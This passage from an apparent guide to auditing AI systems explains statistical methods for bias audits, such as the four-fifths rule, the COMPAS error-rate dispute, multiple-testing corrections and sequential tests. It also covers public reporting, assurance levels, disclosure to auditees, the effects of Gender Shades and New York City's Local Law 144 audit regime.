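Counting only the 23 or so photographs that didn't already show women raises the limit to about 13%. The limit also applies only to similar photographs. The pair picked theirs by hand, so the calculation doesn't cover babies, crowds or badly lit faces if they had none of those. They could conclude little more than "nearly always, for photographs like these".

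A result that shows no faults is harder to interpret when the auditor searched for them by moving from one suspicious area to the next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a search as a contest between two null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that it performs acceptably on every group of cases above a certain size, which the auditor can refute by finding one group on which it doesn't. The auditor's null hypothesis is that their search will find such a group within a set budget. If a long search finds nothing, the auditor can reject the second hypothesis, but that conclusion applies only to this particular search.

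Zhou and colleagues prove that surviving the search guarantees soundness only if the auditor's method is certain to eventually find a bad group whenever one exists. Few auditors can promise that. So when a developer says "outside experts found no serious problems", readers learn very little unless they also know how the experts searched and what else those experts have found.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

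The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978). The EEOC generally regards an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". This ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the highest.

A significance test asks something else. It produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the tool really passed both groups at the same rate. For two groups of equal size, the auditor first calculates:

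z = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × 2/n]

- p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two selection rates.
- p is the average of the two.
- n is the number of people in each group.

The further z is from zero, the smaller the p-value. If the rates are 20% and 15%, with 100 people in each group, z is 0.05 ÷ 0.054, or 0.93, and the p-value is about 0.35. The table shows two more cases.

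| Selection rates | People per group | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | 100 | 0.75 | Fails | 0.35 |
| 20% and 15% | 500 | 0.75 | Fails | 0.04 |
| 20% and 19% | 50,000 | 0.95 | Passes | Below 0.0001 |

With 100 people per group, the gap could easily be due to chance, but with 500 that is unlikely. With 50,000, the tool passes the rule comfortably but almost certainly treats the groups differently, and about 500 people in the less-selected group missed out as a result.

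The ratio measures the size of a gap, and the p-value measures how easily chance could produce it. Neither measures whether the gap is fair. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. Lam and colleagues likewise expect a bias audit to include both measures.

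In the middle row of the table, the p-value of 0.04 is decent evidence that the two rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.57 to 0.98. Reporting the interval would be more accurate than announcing that the tool "fails the four-fifths rule".

In small samples the rule raises many false alarms. If a tool passes 20% of applicants regardless of group, and 100 people from each of two groups apply, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 43% of the time. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* also produced frequent false alarms, and adding a significance test removed many of them. But a significance test misses many real differences in small samples. If the true rates were 20% and 15%, an audit with 100 people per group would get a significant result only about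 15% of the time, so a small employer with a biased tool would usually pass. The EEOC's guidelines suggest a better remedy for small samples, which is to look at results from a longer period or from similar employers.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as selected. Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who counted everyone on the list as selected could get a perfect ratio of 1, even if nearly all the women were on page four.

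### The COMPAS dispute

People can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a system is fair. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, Northpointe's reoffending score, using records of about 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years. These are the results:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
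|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend who had been flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate: share of those who reoffended who had not been flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged people in each group reoffended.

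Both were describing the data correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also from 2016, why the two kinds of equality conflict. The four measures are tied together by an identity:

FPR = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false-positive rate.
- b is the base rate.
- PPV is the precision (short for "positive predictive value").
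- FNR is the false-negative rate.

The identity follows from counting people. Out of N defendants, bN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × bN of them. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − b)N people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate. For black defendants in Broward County, the rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. For white defendants, it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%.

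Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending base rates of 50% and 30%, and a score has the same precision (70%) and the same false-negative rate (30%) for both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them, along with 150 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them, along with 90 of the 700 who don't, so the false-positive rate is 13%.

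The developer could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 30% by flagging 120 more people who won't reoffend. But then only half the flags in that group would be correct, compared with 70% in the first. No score that correctly flags anyone can equalise all three measures unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The auditor has to choose between precision and the false-positive rate, ideally before seeing the results. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know the precision. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the false-positive rate, because that is the risk of being wrongly treated as dangerous. The false-positive rate, which ProPublica used, seems closer to the harm that worries most people about these scores, but Northpointe's use of precision was also legitimate.

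Another weakness of all the figures in the table is that they rely on records of who was booked into jail for a new offence, not who committed one. If the police were more likely to catch black offenders than white ones, the base rates are wrong and so is everything calculated from them.

### Many groups and many looks

An auditor who tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, which is a reason to correct for the number of tests. If the groups overlap, as women and black women do, the tests aren't independent and the chance is usually lower.

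The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, only p-values below 0.0025 count as significant. Suppose the five smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04. The auditor would report five disparities without the correction and only the first with it.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The auditor keeps every result up to the last one within its limit, here the first three. This method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a list of leads for engineers to check. Bonferroni's stricter correction suits a public accusation because it limits the chance of making any false accusation.

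The four-fifths rule has a version of the same problem, because it compares every group with whichever group did best, and in small samples that group's high pass rate is usually partly due to chance. If every applicant has a 20% chance of passing, whatever their group, and 100 people from each of seven groups apply, at least one group's pass rate will nearly always be less than four-fifths of the best group's.

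Checking the data repeatedly also produces false alarms. An auditor who checks the p-value at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, will find a fair tool biased about 14% of the time. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to get a "significant" result eventually. An auditor who took New York's wording literally, and kept asking for data until the result was significant, could therefore find bias at any employer.

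Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits cause similar problems. Reusing data across audits invalidates the usual guarantees, and false alarms still add up over the years even if auditors collect fresh data each time.

A fixed plan avoids the problem of repeated looks, but it's wasteful when experts have to grade each answer by hand. Zhou and colleagues treat the audit as a series of bets, which lets the auditor check the results as often as they like. Suppose a medical chatbot should answer at least 90% of questions correctly for every group of patients, and the auditor suspects that it gets only 70% right for some groups. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. A wrong answer is three times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 90% (0.3 ÷ 0.1), so each wrong answer triples the money. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78.

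If the chatbot is good enough for every group, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every answer, switch to a more suspicious group at any time, and stop at $20 with a valid finding. Four wrong answers out of nine would be enough to reach $20. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, methods like this sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

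Because the auditor picks the cases that look worst, the results can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong for patients in general.

### Who labels the outputs?

A hiring tool's decision is a yes or no, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful or a face looks more feminine. Mistakes in these judgements can make a disparity appear where none exists or hide a real one.

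Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the auditor has another AI model label 1,000 of them. The AI judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so the apparent rate of harm is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

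true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

That gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05), or 2%.

The results are more misleading if the judge makes different mistakes for different groups. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers when the user writes in a certain dialect. The apparent rate for those users will be 11.6%, and the auditor will report that the chatbot is much more harmful to them even though it treats everyone the same. To catch this, people should label a random sample of answers from each group, and the auditor should use those labels to measure the judge's errors for each group.

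Human labels need checking too. The usual check is to have two people label the same items and count how often they agree, but they can often agree by chance. If each calls 90% of answers harmless, they would agree 82% of the time even if they labelled at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 85% would be hardly better than chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

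Where possible, labellers should also work without knowing the hypothesis or which group an output belongs to. Ishmael knew he was looking for feminine features when he wrote his notes, which probably made him more likely to find them.

### From a disparity to its cause

A well-measured disparity can have a cause that the auditor hasn't thought of. Suppose the warehouse tool passes 30% of applicants for day shifts and 10% of applicants for night shifts, whether they are men or women. If 400 men apply for days and 100 for nights, 130 of the 500 pass. If 100 women apply for days and 400 for nights, 70 of the 500 pass. The women's impact ratio is 0.54, entirely because more of them applied for night shifts.

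A tool may still discriminate even if it seems fair when the auditor compares like with like. If the employer's software had steered women towards the night shift, for example, comparing applicants within each shift would hide the discrimination. To decide whether to adjust for something, the auditor needs to know how it came about, which the statistics don't show.

An experiment is usually better evidence of a cause. If the auditor suspects that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, they can resubmit everyone's applications with the gaps filled in. If the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.95, the gaps account for most of the disparity. The experiment won't show whether the tool misjudged a particular applicant. For that, Cen and Alur suggest a more localised audit, for example changing one detail at a time in that person's application.

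Who has to prove the cause has recently come into dispute in American employment law. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers into discriminating by race to avoid unequal results.

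In the opinion behind the announcement, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) requires people who bring such a claim to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. They must also identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less unequal results. The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way of pursuing a valid interest.

This choice of presumption also decided the verdict on the warehouse tool, and the opinion moves most of the burden onto the applicant, the party least likely to have the data. The opinion is right that a disparity alone doesn't identify its cause, as the night-shift example shows. But the opinion would be easier to accept if applicants could get the records they need to find the cause. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures*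 (2026), the EEOC also plans to drop the rules that make employers keep such records.

The guidelines are still in force. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House for review, but the law firm Seyfarth points out that the existing rules apply until the EEOC finishes replacing them. Seyfarth also points out that liability for unequal results is written into the Civil Rights Act, so an agency can't abolish it.

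Auditors can still use 0.8 as a warning sign whatever happens to the guidelines, but under the new opinion a ratio alone would do little to help a rejected applicant in court. An audit that tested alternatives would help more. With the employer's records of how well past recruits performed, the auditor could rerun the tool without the penalty for employment gaps, then check whether more women pass and whether the scores still predict who does the job well.

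## Step five: reporting in public

Somebody who hears that the warehouse hiring tool passes women at 0.75 times the rate for men can't tell whether the figure comes from 40 applications or 40,000, who chose them, or whether the vendor has since changed the tool. To let readers judge the finding for themselves, the auditor should report:

- the question, and the standard for judging the answer
- what the audit covered, what it left out and why
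- the auditor's access to the system, its records and the staff
- the method, in enough detail for another auditor to repeat it
- the results, with their margins of error
- who chose and paid the auditor, and any other ties between auditor and auditee
- what the public version leaves out
- the conditions under which the conclusion lapses.

An auditor's reason for excluding a risk can be informative. Readers have grounds for suspicion if the company refused access, but they learn nothing about the risk if the auditor lacked time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give these reasons and to recommend remedies for any problems they find.

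Evaluators of frontier models have often left the context of their evaluations out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, scored zero on selection and pay. Developers that test their own models may leave this out because it seems obvious, but outside evaluators don't have that reason. An evaluator with an awkward arrangement could still have earned full marks by disclosing and explaining it.

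### Findings and opinions

A research report on the warehouse tool would estimate how differently the tool treats men and women, whereas an assurance auditor gives a formal opinion. Lam and colleagues want the auditor to publish that opinion, the overall outcome and whether the auditee met each criterion, along with a summary of the work and a statement of independence.

An opinion is easier to act on, because an employer or insurer can use a plain yes or no, but it also hides a lot of what the auditor found. For example, one criterion that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York's hiring law requires the auditee to disclose impact ratios for all disfavoured groups. An employer could meet it by disclosing a ratio of 0.5, and a job applicant who saw "met" might easily think that the auditor had found no bias. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), about audits of software that interprets DNA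 evidence, describes how auditors can comply with a standard without achieving what its writers intended.

Publishing the numbers beside the opinion would mostly solve this. Here is how an auditor might summarise an invented audit of the warehouse tool:

| Topic | The auditor's summary |
|---|---|
| Question and standard | Does version 3.1 pass women at less than 0.8 times the rate for men (the four-fifths rule)? Does a woman's name lower an application's score? |
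| Scope | We examined all applications to one employer from March to May 2026. We did not examine race, age or whether high scorers do the job well, because the employer did not ask us to. |
| Access | We could submit applications and see the scores. The employer gave us its records. The vendor showed us its manual but refused to show us the code. |
| Method and results | The tool passed 400 of 2,000 men (20%) and 180 of 1,200 women (15%), a ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval: 0.64 to 0.88). We also submitted 600 matched pairs that differed only in the name, and both copies always got the same score. When we filled in gaps in employment and resubmitted the real applications, the ratio rose to 0.94. |
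| Conclusion | The tool fell short of the four-fifths rule in these months, though its long-run ratio could be above 0.8. Employment gaps account for most of the disparity. If names matter at all, they probably affect fewer than 1 in 200 similar applications. |
| Recommendation | The employer should check whether the scores still predict job performance without the penalty for gaps. |
| Payment | The employer chose us and paid a fixed fee in advance. We do no other business with the employer or the vendor. |
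| Withheld | At the vendor's request, we removed two pages that quote its manual. Our conclusions do not depend on them. |
| Vendor's response | The vendor told us that people with employment gaps leave sooner, but gave us no data. |
| Expiry | These conclusions lapse on May 31, 2027, or earlier if the vendor updates the tool or the employer changes the pass mark. |

### When a conclusion expires

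An accurate finding can go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as venture capital investors. The models read pitches from founders who differed only in name and university, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. The providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. The fourth had kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

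In New York, employers can rely on a bias audit for up to a year, but the providers Facchini studied promised only zero to six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it promised.

The general finding of the 2025 audit held up better than its exact figures. In every run, at every date, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. The surviving model still did so a year later, though the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. An auditor could therefore give separate expiry conditions for the general finding and the exact figures.

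Facchini wants a change of model to trigger a new audit, and wants providers to attach a version record to every response so that customers can tell when the model has changed. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-changing things, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. They admit that nobody has agreed how big a change must be to invalidate an audit's conclusion. Until there is agreement, the auditor can at least list the changes that would invalidate theirs, such as a new model version, a relaxed safety filter or access to a new tool.

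### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much of a conclusion depends on trusting what the company says. The cost figures are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests one system, mostly from outside, and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company states |
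| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some of the company's tests, inspects records, interviews staff, and checks that the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Monitors models, training runs and major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
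| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Looks for deliberate deception, using tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

Suppose an auditor reports finding no sign that a company has secretly trained a dangerous model. The conclusion could be worded identically at AAL-1, AAL-2 and AAL-3, but the evidence behind it would differ. At AAL-1, it means little more than that the company denied the training and the documents didn't contradict the denial. At AAL-2, the auditor has sampled the company's records, but secret training could have left traces elsewhere. At AAL-3, the auditor has accounted for how the company used its computing power, so hiding a large training run would take sophisticated fraud.

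The level measures confidence, not safety. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if auditors and companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with interviews and access to internal evidence, resembled AAL-2 in some ways. But METR addressed a fairly narrow question about the speed of research, while AAL-2 also covers a company's wider safety practices.

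A weakness of the scale is that each level combines access, duration, breadth and independence, while a real audit can be strong on one and weak on another. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as "preliminary sketches" and concede that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. They include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

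The scale also suits cooperative audits of whole companies better than uninvited tests of a single product. Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access when they measured how often Microsoft's software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. But they didn't have to trust anything Microsoft told them, so their finding was much more secure than "limited assurance" would suggest. A report should probably state the assumptions behind each conclusion as well as the overall level.

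Even an imperfect scale could make audits easier to compare. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined published audits of large online platforms and found that auditors' approaches and technical depth varied widely.

### Telling the auditee first

On December 19, 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on February 9, 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) recommends this approach, which is adapted from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in software tell the company privately, give it time to respond, and then publish even if the company has fixed the flaw. IBM used the seven weeks to prepare an update, and Buolamwini presented the company's new results alongside the original ones.

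Notifying the company before publication protects users if the report would help attackers exploit a flaw, and it lets the company point out mistakes. It also gives the company time to change the system quietly and deny that the problem existed, or to have its lawyers threaten the auditor. Auditors should save all their evidence before they give notice, and set the publication date in advance. A long wait is hard to justify if the system is harming people who could avoid it once they knew.

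A company that sees a draft may try to negotiate the conclusion. Lam and colleagues would let the company object only to factual errors and to omissions that materially affect the report. Brundage and colleagues would also let the company supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor has to correct the report if the warehouse vendor can show that the auditor tested version 3.0 by mistake, but if the vendor only thinks "fell short" sounds harsh, it can say so in its published response.

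Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. It would also help if auditors listed every substantive change they made after the company saw the draft, so that readers could check whether the auditors had softened their conclusions.

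### How much to publish

Most people who work on audits favour disclosure, but they disagree about how much. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 82% of 152 respondents wanted the law to require it. About half of these wanted auditors to release their full code, methods and results, while the rest would accept key figures alone. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for links to their work, only four supplied any results, and several others said they had promised their clients confidentiality.

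The main argument for full publication is that other people can find the auditor's mistakes. Critics could argue about the scope of the pymetrics audit because its auditors had published the contract. Lam and colleagues add that a secret audit only makes the public trust the auditor instead of the company, and then somebody needs to audit the auditor. Publication also seems to help auditors' reputations. When the survey asked who was best in the field, every individual named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit.

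However, a full report could reveal trade secrets, personal data or ways around a model's safeguards, and could spoil the test questions for later audits. Companies might also stop volunteering for audits, though this objection is much weaker where audits are compulsory. The surveyed auditors already ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited among their two biggest obstacles, and some interviewees blamed lawyers who would rather their clients didn't know about a fault than be liable for it.

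Brundage and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions of the audit report. The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

It would be safer for the auditor to write the public summary, since a company can flatter itself even with accurate wording. Readers also need to know where the redactions are, what kind of material they cover and whether the conclusion depends on it. Anthropic's promise not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable is a good minimum, but readers can't check whether a company has kept such a promise, so somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or a second auditor, should read the unredacted version.

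How much of an audit report should be kept secret depends on the system. A vendor of hiring software would struggle to justify withholding more than a few pages. A frontier AI developer has a much better case for withholding the details of its safeguards, but not for withholding the fact that they failed.

### What happened after Gender Shades

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test on the three companies named in the original study and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each company's software got people's gender wrong.

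| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The software from all three named companies had improved greatly, most of all for darker-skinned women. Making it fairer didn't make it worse for anyone else, as error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. But Amazon's software was about as bad for darker-skinned women as IBM's and Face++'s had been before the audit.

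The comparison can't establish that naming companies made them act. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The two companies also weren't a random sample, because the researchers picked Amazon for promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos for having publicly discussed the original study.

The companies' actions and statements are better evidence. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once added to the pressure, because none of them wanted to be the one that hadn't fixed the problem. That is plausible, but a single case can't separate the effect of naming competitors from that of newspaper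 coverage.

The companies could also have improved their scores by training on the test photographs. This seems unlikely, since the researchers hadn't shared the collection with any company, but the original paper described it well enough for someone to rebuild it. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%. Its figure may have been accurate, but it came from an easier test, which is why a report has to describe the method as well as the result.

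Fixing the audited fault didn't fix every related problem. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to make its software fairer. It built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

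### Which audits lead to change

Gender Shades was unusually influential. Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of 341 academic audits and of work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to any accountability, and that the academic ones often had no clear effect. Academics seldom demanded a specific change. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias and only 14% mentioned accountability.

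Journalists had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues credit audits by ProPublica and The Markup with helping to end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. Such work also contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Campaigners got results through the courts, as when the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

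The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear, partly because clients keep the work confidential. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its hiring software after an audit by ORCAA, but only once a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics thought the audit was too general to support any specific demand.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that naming a target, asking for something specific and getting the findings to people who can use them matter more than who the auditor is or whether the audit comes before or after release. This fits with the success of journalists, who routinely do most of these things.

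The comparison between professions is less reliable than the advice. Birhane and colleagues compared hundreds of academic papers with the work of two of the best-known newsrooms in the field, and nobody knows how many newspaper investigations of algorithms had no effect. They also acknowledge that academic work can take years to have an effect.

Being ignored seems to be normal for auditors. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. About two-thirds said they needed but didn't have a commitment from auditees to fix problems by a set date. An auditor with a contract could ask for that commitment before starting work, when the company is still keen to be audited.

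More recent evidence is thin and consists mostly of success stories. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites Twitter's image cropping, Gender Shades and an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. Outside audits showed that DUO's algorithm was discriminatory, and the affected students obtained redress. These cases show that audits can lead to change, but we can't estimate how often they do from a list of successes.

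A better estimate would require auditors to recheck companies, including those that never replied. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most follow-ups have only repeated a one-off audit later, and proposes a system that regularly tests language models' moderation of social issues. An auditor who began regular tests before publishing a report could see whether a company's error rate was already falling, which Raji and Buolamwini couldn't tell for Amazon and Kairos.

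## Audits required by law

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, postponed it twice and began to enforce it on July 5, 2023. Researchers have since examined the audits that employers published, and the state has examined the city's enforcement, so we know much more about this law than about other AI audit laws. The results are mostly disappointing, for fairly clear reasons.

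### What New York asks for

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the employer must make sure an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The vendor may have its own tool audited but doesn't have to. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial stake in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

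If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these shares to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate.

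The employer has to post a summary of the audit, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The employer doesn't have to act on the results. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may have broken other laws against discrimination. The law depends on applicants, who might read the audit and avoid a biased employer, and on regulators or lawyers, who might read it and take legal action against the employer.

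### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an applicant could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Eleven employers had published both.

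Even these figures probably overstate how common the reports were. The researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, but added employers from a pilot search that had already found 14 with audit reports.

The students found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but the researchers couldn't show that any of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used a tool the law covers. Others may have notified candidates by email, or put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

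An employer can also decide that its tool isn't covered. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore not covered, but it would be if it gave the score slightly more weight, a difference that nobody outside the company can see.

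When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This may have helped applicants in the city, but we don't know whether the people who replaced the tools were any fairer.

### Why the published ratios looked so good

Some of the 18 employers had posted identical reports, leaving 13 different ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8.

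The published audits probably weren't typical. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors in those interviews said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

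Employers have a rational motive for breaking the audit law. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring one. A company's lawyer could reasonably advise that complying is the greater financial risk.

Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of the audits find a ratio below 0.8. If 90% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 10% of those with bad results do, the public will see 54 audits with good results and 4 with bad ones. About 93% of published audits will show good results, compared with 60% of all audits.

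### Auditing 116 audits

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

In this study, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because that study counted ratios and this one counted audits. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, scattered at random, and each report contains 30 ratios, about half of all reports will have at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them.

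The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more people with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool is known to have selected s of the a applicants in a group, and x other applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between:

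s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Both figures are based on the assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group, with all of them rejected in the lower figure and all of them selected in the upper one.

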